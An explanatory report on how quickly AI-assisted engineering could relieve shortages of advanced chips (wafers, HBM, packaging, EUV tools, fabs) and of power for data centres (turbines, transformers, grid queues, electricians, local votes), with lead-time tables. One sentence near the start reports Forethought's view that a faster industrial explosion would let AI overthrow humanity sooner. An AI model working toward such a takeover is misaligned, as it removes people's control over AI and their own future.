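# Could AI research quickly remove the physical bottlenecks in chipmaking and electricity supply?

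## What is being asked, and what does a reader need to know first?

AI systems run on specialised computer chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres that draw as much electricity as a city. In late 2026, AI companies want more chips and power than they can get. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that supplies of gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips have all tightened over the past year. AI also does a growing share of the world's research and engineering, so it could help to end these shortages.

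Suppose that from tomorrow AI could do the work of every chip and power engineer. Forecasters disagree about how quickly this would increase the supply of chips and electricity. Some expect enormous changes within a few years. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI, quotes the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" after a year or two of work. Producing enough chips seems modest by comparison. Others start from the factories and power lines that somebody would still have to build. Kauf's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), a presentation for the International Energy Agency (IEA), plots the bottlenecks in data-centre construction on a scale of years. Because of such bottlenecks, the agency's outlook for data-centre electricity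 use in 2030 has hardly changed since 2025, although investment has surged.

Forecasters care about the answer because of a possible feedback loop. Computing power is one of the main inputs to AI development, so more chips and electricity would speed that development up, and more capable AI might in turn speed up the production of both. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, describes how this loop could lead to an industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth of physical production once automated factories build more automated factories. Forethought argues that a country with a lead in AI and robotics could then quickly gain a decisive military advantage, and that a faster explosion would mean AI could overthrow humanity sooner. If construction limits the pace instead, governments would get some years of warning from building sites and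 machine orders. That warning would cover only physical growth, since better software can also make AI more capable on existing chips.

### How a chip gets made

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia design chips almost entirely on computers. They first decide what a chip should do, then turn those requirements into a detailed model of its logic and use software to translate the model into a physical layout. Along the way they simulate the design and prove parts of the logic correct. For a leading AI chip, this takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

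The layout then goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on wafers, which are discs of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. Specialised machines first write the pattern onto photomasks, which work rather like stencils. The fab's machines deposit a thin film on a wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical and shine ultraviolet light through the mask. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, and chemicals or gases etch away the film beneath the gaps. At some stages a machine also fires ions into the silicon to change how well it conducts. The cycle repeats for each of the chip's dozens of layers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines for it.

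Producing a finished wafer involves thousands of steps and can take more than three months, according to *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li 2023), an article on ASML's website. IAPS points out that machines already do almost all of the handling inside a fab. People in the fab oversee and repair the machines and look for improvements.

After fabrication, a saw cuts the wafer into individual chips, from a few dozen to several thousand depending on their size. The manufacturer tests them and packages the good ones. Packaging an AI processor is demanding because the processor must receive data very quickly from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that conventional packaging cannot fit in enough connections, so advanced packaging is used to join the processor and memory into one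 module. In the main version, CoWoS, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The module then goes through a final round of tests at extreme temperatures and voltages.

Few companies can do any of this at the leading edge. TSMC fabricates nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the HBM. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) concludes that output grows only as fast as the slowest part of the supply chain. If TSMC doubled its production of processors but HBM production stayed the same, the number of finished AI modules would barely change.

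### How power reaches a data centre

One AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, roughly as much as a microwave oven. The Stargate campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 gigawatts, the same as 313,000 typical American homes, based on figures in Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. Computing equipment uses only 50% to 70% of a data centre's energy, according to *Power Grid Infrastructure for AI Data Centers* (Sajadi, Za'ter and colleagues, 2026). Cooling uses most of the rest.

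Power plants generate electricity from gas, coal, uranium, water, wind or sunlight. Transformers then raise its voltage, because high-voltage lines lose less energy over long distances. These lines make up the transmission network. Near the users, transformers in substations lower the voltage, and local distribution lines carry the power to homes and businesses. A very large user such as a data centre may connect directly to the transmission network.

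To connect a new power plant or data centre to the grid, its developer applies to the grid operator and joins an interconnection queue, the waiting list for a connection. The operator simulates the grid at peak demand with the project attached, looks for lines or transformers that would overload, and estimates the cost of upgrading them. If the developer decides to go on, the operator works out the physical connection and quotes a price for it, the two sides sign an agreement, and the utility starts building. When a developer drops out, the operator may have to redo the studies for projects further back in the queue, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now build. *Power from the Grid* puts the usual delay for large users in the United States at two to five years.

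Some companies avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating power on site. When xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply only eight megawatts, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines there. However, gas turbines are also in short supply.

### Finding a method, proving it and building enough of it

Producers can increase output by building more of what already exists or by inventing something better. An invention adds little to supply until someone has shown that it works reliably at full scale and then built it in large quantities. People who argue about the effects of AI often don't distinguish between these stages.

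Energy technologies have often taken decades to go from invention to wide use. IEA's *Reaching net zero emissions demands faster innovation* dates the discovery of the photovoltaic effect to the late 1830s and the first solar cell to the 1880s, but solar power did not reach 1% of the world's electricity until 2015. Lithium-ion batteries moved faster, from prototypes in the 1980s to the mass market by 2010. A separate IEA report puts the time between first prototype and commercial sale at 10 to 30 years for solar cells, lithium-ion batteries and LEDs.

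New technologies could develop faster than these dates suggest, because few buyers wanted the product for much of that history. The IEA observes that urgent need or a good business opportunity can make innovation much quicker, and today's shortage of chips and power creates both. Construction can also be fairly quick once a technology is mature. Sajadi and colleagues give one to two years for a new solar plant in the United States.

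Chipmaking goes through the same stages. A laboratory may demonstrate a new kind of transistor on a single wafer. A fab then has to make it on thousands of wafers. Contamination or a slightly misadjusted machine at any of the many steps can spoil the result, so engineers have to correct the process until most of the chips work. Even then, only one production line can make the new transistor, and increasing output requires more fabs and machines.

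AI has already produced very large gains in discovery. An article in RiEnergia credits it with helping scientists find the three-dimensional structures of proteins 45,000 times faster. A large part of the disagreement between the two sides is about how much of such a gain would carry over to testing at scale and to construction.

### Lead time, doubling time and yield

Lead time is the time from the decision to build or order something to its first useful output. In an overview of ways to expand a grid, the IEA gives new high-voltage lines a lead time of seven years or more. A line ordered in January 2027 would therefore carry its first power in 2034 at the earliest. If a data centre that needs the line is started at the same time and takes two years to build, it will stand idle for at least five years. Finishing it a year sooner would only add a year to the wait. When work can be done in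 parallel, the longest lead time sets the completion date, but the lead times of steps that must follow one another add up. Some grid improvements are faster than new lines. Dynamic line rating, which adjusts the permitted load on a line to current conditions such as the weather, takes one to two years and can add 20% to 30% to the line's capacity.

Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. It equals ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by the continuous growth rate *g*. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the AI chips added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Nine months is 0.75 years, so *g* is 0.693 / 0.75, or about 0.92 per year. At that pace, the capacity added each quarter grows about 2.5-fold in one year and 16-fold in three. Part of this growth comes from better chips, so the number of chips has risen more slowly.

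An industry can have both a short doubling time and a long lead time. If its factories take three years to build, it can still double its output every year by starting enough of them three years in advance. But it will have trouble meeting a need that nobody foresaw, because for the first three years any extra output has to come from factories that are already built or under construction.

One way to get more out of an existing fab is to raise its yield, the share of its chips that work. Suppose a wafer holds 60 processors and 30 of them work, a yield of 50%. If engineers raise the yield to 80%, the same wafer gives 48 working processors, an increase of 60% without new machines. But even a perfect yield would give only 60, which is 25% more than 48. Any further increase would have to come from more wafers or from designs that need less silicon.

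### Three cases

"AI does the engineering" can describe very different scenarios. The three below differ in who does the computer work and who does the physical work.

| Case | Work at a computer | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools of 2026 | AI does a growing share; people direct it | People, with today's machines |
| Cognitive automation | AI does all of it | People, with today's machines |
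| Full automation | AI does all of it | Robots do all of it |

Cognitive automation would extend beyond design offices to grid operators' studies, construction planning and the analysis of faults in fabs. It could also change manual work, since AI could direct the people who do it. Forethought imagines workers carrying phones with cameras and microphones and receiving advice from AI in real time. At first, however, the number of electricians, cranes and EUV machines would stay the same.

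Full automation also removes the shortage of manual workers, once there are enough robots. Forethought expects that making the first large batch will take years, even after a perfect humanoid robot exists. Having enough robots doesn't settle how long a wafer must spend in a fab or a new machine must spend in testing, because that depends on the process as well as on who carries it out.

Many answers that seem to contradict each other assume different cases. Kauf describes supply chains as they work now, with people building the turbines and power lines. Cotra assumes superhuman agents. Forethought tentatively estimates that the world's stock of robots could double in about a year, assuming robots that can do any physical job, including making more robots. A power line could take seven years in Kauf's case and far less in Forethought's, and both estimates could be correct.

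Epoch AI therefore proposes that forecasters choose one specific technology and write down what they assume about the AI before estimating how long the work would take. The assumptions should include how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control. Even then, two people who both assume cognitive automation can disagree about how much more a perfectly managed fab could produce, or how far a grid operator could shorten its queue with unlimited engineering labour. The answer depends on which machines, materials and permits limit supply.

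## What limits the supply of advanced chips, and how long would each limit take to lift?

In 2025, memory and packaging limited how many AI chips companies could make. During 2026, wafers became the scarcest input, and TSMC now attributes this to a shortage of the machines that process them. Some of these limits would take months to lift and others more than four years.

### Wafers

AI processors come from TSMC's most advanced manufacturing processes, with names such as 3-nanometre, or N3. The names mark generations of technology and no longer match the size of any part of the chip. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's wafers at the 3- to 5-nanometre generations. World output of these wafers was 3.2 to 3.5 million in the year to August 2025, roughly when fabs made the processors for 2025's AI chips.

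Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, used only about 12% of those wafers, or some 400,000, but more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging capacity. A designer that wanted more wafers in 2025 could try to outbid the makers of phones and computers, but there were few buyers outside these four to outbid for memory or packaging. Epoch AI concludes that HBM and packaging were the main bottleneck that year.

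The data end in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, so they don't cover the move to TSMC's N3 process in 2026. Most AI processors in 2025 used 4- and 5-nanometre processes, but all the main designers are moving to N3 in 2026, and phone makers use it too. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their figures imply a total of at least a million N3 wafers in 2026. They expect TSMC to run its N3 lines at more than 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC is also moving some process steps to other fabs. In March 2026 they predicted that TSMC would be unable to meet demand for another two years.

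The quickest way to get more AI processors is to use wafers meant for phone chips, because it requires no new machines. Smartphones were due to receive 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, and Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of these would make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors. But AI companies can take those wafers only once, so the room for further gains shrinks. When AI's share of N3 rises from 60% to 86%, the number of AI wafers grows by more than 40% even if total output stays the same, but going from 86% to 100% would add only another 16%. After that, designers would need more N3 capacity, a newer process or designs that get more computing from each wafer.

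### Memory

Extra processors are of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The world market for HBM grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, according to estimates from the manufacturer Micron used by Epoch AI, though some of that growth may reflect higher prices. Each new generation of processor also needs more memory. Nvidia's Rubin chips have 50% more HBM than its previous Blackwell chips, so memory makers would have to raise output by half just to supply the same number of processors.

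HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, and is made on the same wafers as ordinary DRAM. Manufacturers could therefore switch some production to HBM, but they would make much less memory in total. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that HBM4, the generation arriving in 2026, takes nearly four times as much.

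They also consider a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices, which would free memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, measured in bits. But the same wafers would yield only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM, or 20% to 27% of HBM demand. Chiam and colleagues expect consumer sales to fall by only 10% to 15%, which would free less. Memory makers also have little reason to switch in 2026, because ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that it is now about as profitable as HBM, or more so.

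A larger increase needs new fabs. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told investors in July that memory makers were planning several "megafabs" to start up in phases over the coming years. ASML expected its memory-related machine sales to grow by more than 75% in 2026, according to Benzinga's transcript, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Better yields could increase supply sooner. Nvidia wants HBM4 to transfer data at about 11 gigabits per second on each connection, and the manufacturers have trouble making enough stacks that reach this speed.

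### Advanced packaging

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to put it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Capacity therefore grew almost fivefold in two years. Demand for AI chips only took off in 2023, so TSMC probably had not started this expansion long in advance. It had more than doubled its capacity by the end of 2024, which suggests a lead time of one to two years.

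Packaging is easier to expand than wafer production. Its wiring is much coarser than a processor's transistors, so it doesn't need EUV machines. More companies can also do it. TSMC has passed some of the work to the packaging firms ASE and Amkor, and Google and Amazon are adopting a competing method from Intel. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues considered packaging tight but easing. They argue that TSMC has no reason to build more packaging capacity than its supply of N3 wafers can fill. Even if packaging capacity doubled tomorrow, wafers and HBM would still limit the number of AI chips.

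### Clean rooms and machines

A fab processes wafers in a clean room, a hall with heavily filtered air, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues wrote that TSMC and the memory makers had run out of clean-room space and would have to finish building more before they could install more machines.

By December, TSMC was naming a different cause, a shortage of chipmaking tools. At the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth Arizona fab on 4 December, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, asked for more wafers, and TSMC's head, C.C. Wei, told customers he had none left, according to 何 (2026), in *科技巨頭爭搶晶圓產能 魏哲家直言「台積電一片都不剩」*. Wei said he had invited TSMC's equipment makers "because they did not give us enough tools", as TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026) reports. He advised customers to press the executives there from ASML, Applied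 Materials and Lam Research instead of TSMC. The audience laughed, but he ended on a serious note, saying that TSMC kept expanding while its suppliers kept falling short on deliveries. Six months earlier, he had called supply only "a little bit tight", according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*.

ASML's statements support Wei on the next two years. In July, ASML (2026) said it would have capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and planned to add 30% for 2027. It was also looking into another 30% for 2028. These increases would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. On 14 October, Fouquet said these increases would not be enough. In ASML's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), he says the company is looking for ways to expand further, "especially in 2028 and beyond". Some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

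It is less clear that ASML caused the 2026 shortage. Its EUV machine shipments are rising more than 50% this year. As late as July, its finance chief, Roger Dassen, described 85 machines in 2027 as a fair balance between what customers wanted and what ASML and its suppliers could deliver. Customers then raised their forecasts. TSMC's demand for fab equipment nearly doubled within six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months*.

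TSMC was also late to expand. The AI boom began in late 2022, but Chiam and colleagues point out that the company's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. To produce more wafers in December 2026, TSMC would have needed to order many of the machines in 2024 or early 2025, so some of the delay came from its late orders rather than from its suppliers.

The companies that make chipmaking machines have many unfilled orders. ASML had orders worth €38.8 billion at the end of 2025, more than its sales for that year, and Applied Materials had $15 billion at the end of its 2025 financial year. HardverFokusz.hu's *Elfogyott a TSMC szabad gyártási kapacitása* (2026), which gives these figures, treats them as evidence of a backlog that could last for years. But customers often order machines well before they need them, so some of these orders may be on schedule.

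TechSpot seems to overstate the case when it concludes from Wei's speech that construction speed is no longer the problem, as TSMC had just started another building. Companies will need finished clean rooms for the additional machines of 2028. If ASML delivered twice as many machines in 2027, floor space could easily become the limit again.

### Why EUV machines are hard to multiply

Air and glass absorb extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and guide the light with mirrors instead of lenses. To produce the light, a powerful laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second and turns them into a glowing plasma. The German company Trumpf makes the laser. Zeiss, also in Germany, makes the mirrors and polishes them until they deviate from their intended shape by less than a nanometre. ASML assembles and tests the machine, takes it apart for transport,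 and rebuilds it in the customer's fab. Assembly and installation each take months. In October, Reuters reported that ASML was trying to shorten assembly.

Fouquet told investors in July that ASML could reach 110 machines a year by making better use of its existing clean rooms, so the planned increases do not require new buildings. But its suppliers also have to keep up. ASML's annual report for 2025 states that Zeiss's capacity limits how many lithography machines ASML can make, according to *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (James, 2026).

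Zeiss is adding about 25,000 square metres of space for production and related work at its main site in Oberkochen. It broke ground in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT was released. Staff moved into a new office building there more than four years later, in July 2026, according to Evertiq's *Zeiss SMT expands capacity in Oberkochen and key semiconductor markets* (2026). ASML started work on a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). If that project takes as long as the one in Oberkochen, its first building will open around the end of 2030.

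At 30% growth a year, the number of machines ASML ships doubles in about 2.6 years. Wafer capacity can grow faster because newer machines work faster. Dassen estimates that the EUV machines shipped in 2027 will add about 45% more wafer capacity than those shipped in 2026, although there will be only 30% more of them. Another model due in 2027 will process 260 wafers an hour, compared with 230 today, but ASML will make few of them in the first year. Because machines stay in use for many years, total EUV capacity would keep growing even if ASML shipped no more machines in 2027 than in 2026.

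Customers can get extra capacity sooner by upgrading the machines they already have. Dassen says this works "pretty fast" and needs no additional floor space. ASML's revenue from service and upgrades reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, €400 million more than it had forecast, mainly because customers bought more upgrades. Most of the work on an upgrade goes into its design, so better engineering here could raise output within months.

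More EUV machines would only help if fabs could also get enough of their other equipment. ASML also makes immersion machines, which print coarser patterns by shining ordinary ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water. It will ship about 130 of these in 2026, roughly as many as in 2025, and plans 30% more for 2027. Applied Materials and Lam Research supply machines that deposit and etch the films on a wafer. A delay at any of these companies can hold up a production line that is otherwise complete.

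Developing a new kind of chipmaking machine takes much longer than building another copy of an existing one. More than ten years ago, ASML started developing High-NA EUV, which uses larger optics to print finer patterns. Intel now uses it for some of its processors. Samsung plans to start mass production with it in 2028, and TSMC around 2030.

### One wafer from start to finish

Suppose TSMC starts a wafer of AI processors on 1 January 2027. Engineers have already finished the design, which is desk work that AI can speed up. Machines do nearly all of the remaining work.

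A wafer spends three months or more in the fab, but very little of that time in the EUV machine. At 230 wafers an hour, one pass takes about 16 seconds, so even 25 passes would take less than seven minutes. Other steps, such as heating the wafer or growing a film on it, take longer, and the wafer also waits in line between machines. These lines are hard to avoid because a fab has to keep its expensive machines busy, which means always having wafers waiting for them.

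The finished wafer leaves the fab in April. In its supply chain model, Epoch AI assumes that the processors are made about 16 weeks before the finished product ships and packaged about eight weeks before it ships. If the 16 weeks start when the wafer leaves the fab, packaging starts in early June and the module ships in late July, for a total of about seven months. If the 16 weeks include some of the time in the fab, the total is closer to four or five months. Testing and sawing take up part of the time between the fab and packaging, and the processors probably spend much of the rest waiting.

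Better scheduling could shorten the time each wafer spends in a fab, but it would barely change how many chips the fab makes. A fab that starts 1,000 wafers a day and takes 100 days to process each one always has 100,000 wafers inside. If AI cut the processing time to 80 days, 20,000 wafers would come out early. After that, the fab would still produce 1,000 a day, because it would have the same machines.

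The more lasting benefit would be faster learning. When engineers change an early step, they may have to wait until the wafer has gone through all the remaining steps to learn whether the chips work. They can test many changes side by side and check some of them on wafers that go through only part of the process. But if each experiment takes three months and depends on the result of the one before, they can do only four in a year.

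### One fab from decision to full yield

TSMC's first fab in Arizona shows how long the stages of building a fab can take. The company announced the project in May 2020 and began construction in the spring of 2021. The year in between went mostly to design, contracts and permits. Builders then put up the shell and fitted out the clean room with air filters and supplies of power, gases and very pure water. The first machines arrived in December 2022.

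Installing and testing the equipment took almost two more years. Technicians must connect each machine, adjust it and show that it gives the same result on every wafer. In July 2023, TSMC postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough specialists for this work. But it began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, four and a half years after the announcement, and soon reported yields similar to those in Taiwan.

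If AI had done all the desk work and the authorities had granted every permit immediately, the project might have finished up to a year earlier. That would still have left three and a half years of construction, installation and testing. AI could have shortened these stages too, for example by planning the work better or guiding less experienced technicians.

The Arizona fab probably took longer than a typical project because TSMC had not built a leading-edge fab in the United States before, and it tends to build faster in Taiwan. But the fab used a 4-nanometre process that already worked well in Taiwan, and a new process can take much longer to reach a good yield. Chiam and colleagues report that the first version of N3 had poor yields and high costs. Customers adopted N3 widely only after TSMC introduced a simpler version with far fewer EUV layers.

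The Arizona fab that TSMC broke ground on in December 2026 would start volume production in mid-2030 if it took as long as the company's first fab there. It may well be quicker, because TSMC now has experienced staff and contractors in the state. Over the next two years, though, additional wafers can only come from existing fabs and those already under construction.

### Lead times compared

Times in the table run from the decision to the first useful output, unless the entry gives another starting point. Several entries are each based on a single project, and others are estimated from the dates and growth rates above.

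| Way to increase supply | Lead time | What takes most of the time | Likely next limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use phone makers' wafers for AI chips | About 4 to 7 months | Processing and waiting | HBM |
| Upgrade machines already in a fab | Probably months, once an upgrade exists | Physical work | Other machines in the fab |
| Expand advanced packaging | Probably 1 to 2 years | Physical work | Wafers and HBM |
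| Order another EUV machine in December 2026 | Probably 1 to 2 years, plus installation | Waiting for a delivery slot, then physical work | Other machines and clean rooms |
| Build a fab for AI processors | About 4.5 years for TSMC's first in Arizona | Physical work and testing | EUV and other machines |
| Build a memory fab | Probably several years, in phases | Physical work and testing | EUV and other machines |
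| Expand the main site for EUV optics | More than 4 years from groundbreaking | Physical work | Other parts and assembly at ASML |
| Develop a new generation of EUV machine | More than 10 years for High-NA | Desk work, physical work and testing | Production of its optics |

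## What limits the supply of electricity, and how long would each limit take to lift?

A finished AI module can't run until its data centre has power, and getting a grid connection alone can take years. Turbine and transformer makers have too little factory capacity, while studies and permits cause most of the delay in adding grid connections and power lines. Some towns don't want data centres at all. Companies that generate their own power can often start sooner.

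### Gas turbines

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi make most of the world's large gas turbines. By January 2026, GE Vernova had sold all its output through 2028 (Bloomberg Government, *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines*, 2026). By July, it was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026).

Those 116 gigawatts (GW) include firm orders and reservations. GE Vernova expected to be producing 20 GW a year by the third quarter of 2026, and plans 24 GW for 2028 and 30 GW for 2030, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). If output rises steadily between those dates, building all 116 GW will take until about the end of 2030. By November the company expected the total under contract to grow to at least 130 GW by the end of the year, even though its average price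 per kilowatt was on course to be nearly 50% higher than in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026).

Siemens Energy can deliver sooner, in about three years (Jaffe, 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). The company expects to ship 15 to 16 GW in 2026 and has a backlog of 69 GW. Mitsubishi is working to double its 2024 capacity. The shortage has also drawn the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo back to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*).

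These waits depend on factory capacity, which manufacturers can sometimes increase without new buildings. GE Vernova had installed about 325 new machines in its existing turbine plants by mid-2026 and expected to reach 400 by the end of the year. Even so, expanding its capacity from 20 to 30 GW will take four years. The pace is partly a business decision. An analyst at BNP Paribas told Utility Dive that the expansion to 30 GW depends on further firm orders.

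Faster turbine production might not bring many power plants online sooner. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said in April that for many projects "the gas turbines are really not the gating item" (Levin 2026, *GE Vernova's Global Natural Gas Turbine Reservations and Order Backlog Grows*). A project takes about three years from its start, and Strazik named construction, permits and fuel supply as the real constraints. GE Vernova has an interest in saying this, but many of its customers preferred delivery in 2030 to 2029, partly because of their construction schedules.

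### Transformers

In a survey from the second quarter of 2025, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found average lead times of 128 weeks (about two and a half years) for large power transformers and 144 weeks (almost three years) for those that connect power plants to the grid, according to POWER's *Transformers in 2026*. pv magazine (2026) reported in May that analysts at the accounting firm PwC put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years.

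American demand for power-plant transformers rose 274% between 2019 and 2025, and domestic factories could not keep up. Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would cover about 80% of the US supply of power transformers in 2025. Manufacturers are now building more factories. Siemens Energy announced one in Charlotte, North Carolina, in early 2024 and expects to start production there in early 2027. Hitachi Energy plans to open a larger one in Virginia by 2028. Siemens Energy aims to increase its total transformer capacity by 50% by 2030 (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

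Some of the wait for transformers may come from how utilities buy them. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told POWER that there is no shortage and that he can deliver a standard substation transformer within 12 to 14 months. He blames utilities for buying only from suppliers on their approved lists. But Tarver earns money from buyers who look beyond those lists, and his estimate starts only once the buyer has approved the engineering drawings. POWER points out that utilities often have good reasons for their rules, since large transformers are custom-made and must meet strict standards. If Tarver is right about even some orders, utilities could get those transformers about a year sooner by approving more suppliers.

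A transformer also needs switchgear, which disconnects a circuit when something goes wrong. In the same survey, switchgear took an average of 44 weeks to arrive.

### Transmission lines and the interconnection queue

New high-voltage lines take seven years or more, and construction is often the shorter part. Developers first proposed the SunZia line from New Mexico to Arizona in 2006. Construction started in 2023 and was due to finish in 2026. A long line crosses many owners' land and several authorities' territory, and an objection from one of them can force the developer to reroute it and repeat some studies. AI could plan the route and write the applications in days, but the owners and authorities would still have to agree.

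New power plants also have to wait to connect to the grid. At the end of 2025, plants and batteries with a combined capacity of 2,061 GW were in American interconnection queues, more than the capacity of all the country's existing power plants, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report. The median project took well over three years from application to a signed connection agreement, and more than five to start operating.

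These times are starting to fall. The median wait was 4.8 years for projects that started operating in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5 years for those that started in 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). In 2005 the median was 20 months, according to the industry group Advanced Energy United (2026).

The rules for connecting new plants explain much of this wait, as Texas shows. Its grid operator usually connects a plant without first making it pay for upgrades to distant parts of the network, then reduces the plant's output if lines fill up. Projects that reached construction in Texas in 2025 had spent an average of 2.9 years in the queue, according to Enverus' *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends*. A document from the US Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee states that Texas connects projects about two years faster than the rest of the country.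 Developers there use the same turbines and solar panels as developers elsewhere, so the rules probably account for most of the difference.

The rest of the country is changing its rules too. The federal energy regulator ordered reforms in 2023, and developers now drop unpromising projects earlier. The median project that developers withdrew in 2025 had waited 35 months, but for withdrawals in the first half of 2026 the figure was only 21 months. Many grid operators are also adopting AI software for their studies.

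But a much faster queue would not greatly increase the number of new power plants. Projects totaling 536 GW, about ten times the capacity the United States added in 2025, already have a signed or draft agreement. They still need equipment, land, permits and buyers for their electricity. More than 40% of projects withdraw even after signing. Only 13% of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020 was operating by the end of 2025.

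### Skilled trades

The Stargate campus in Abilene, with a planned 1.2 GW, has more than 5,000 workers. The Dwarkesh Podcast's 2025 essay *Thoughts on the AI buildout* uses this ratio to estimate that building 100 GW of data centres would take 417,000 people. That many would be needed only if all the data centres were built at the same time. If each takes two years to build and companies spread the 100 GW over five years, about 170,000 workers would be enough.

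The United States has about 8 million construction workers but only 800,000 electricians, and power plants, fabs and transformer factories are among the projects that need them. Higher pay can attract electricians from other projects within months, and according to the essay, this should ease the shortage over the next few years. Training more electricians takes longer because an apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years. Guidance from AI could shorten the training, though safety rules would still require qualified people for much of the work.

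### Permits and local consent

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count. Almost all of these votes went against the data centres (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota (Capital B, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026). Opponents worry about water use, air pollution and their electricity bills.

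Better engineering could meet some of these objections. For example, a data centre can use cooling that needs little water, and its developer can pay for a dedicated power plant so that neighbours' bills don't rise. But if that plant burns gas, it may add to air pollution, and residents can reject even a flawlessly engineered project. The developer still needs the approval of voters and their representatives, and nobody can say how long it will take to persuade them.

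A local vote blocks one site or one county, so developers can go elsewhere, as long as enough communities still want data centres. But they then have to start again with land, permits and a grid connection, which can delay them by years. Opposition has also reached national politics. Gallino, a professor at the Wharton School, points out that it includes both Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a moratorium on data centre construction, and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis.

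The last column of the table below gives a rough judgement of how much cognitive automation would help.

| Limit in the United States | Lead time in 2026 | What mainly sets it | Help from cognitive automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | About 3 to 5 years | Factory capacity | Some, through better-run factories |
| Large transformers | About 2.5 to 4 years | Factory capacity, partly purchasing rules | Some, through faster design and approval of suppliers |
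| Grid connection for a power plant | Almost 5 years until it operates | Procedure, then construction | Large for the studies, small for construction |
| New transmission line | 7 years or more | Permits and land rights | Large for the paperwork, small for consent |
| Electricians | Months to hire, 4 to 5 years to train | Labour | Some, through guidance on site |
| Local consent | No fixed time | Politics | Little |

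### Ways round the grid

Companies that install gas turbines on site, as xAI did in Memphis, often choose small ones, including models based on jet engines, because they are easier to get and quick to install. GE Vernova received orders for 61 turbines of this type in the second quarter of 2026. A site with its own turbines still needs a gas pipeline and an air pollution permit. In Mississippi, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI faces a possible $6.1 million fine over its data centre construction and a new legal dispute over gas turbines, according to ServerNews.

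Fuel cells also run on natural gas, but they convert it to electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They cause less local air pollution and arrive from the factory as finished units. In 2025, the manufacturer Bloom Energy promised to supply an Oracle data centre within 90 days. It planned to be able to make 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026, about a tenth of GE Vernova's turbine output.

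Some developers build next to an existing power plant and share its grid connection. In July 2026, Texas regulators approved a second data centre, of 260 megawatts (MW), behind the Goodnight wind farm's connection, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*. They required both data centres there to be able to stop drawing power, a total of 525.5 MW, although the wind farm never produces more than 265.5 MW. The developer, Crusoe, objected that this was too much. The regulators answered that cutting off only one data centre would not keep the wind farm's output available to other customers.

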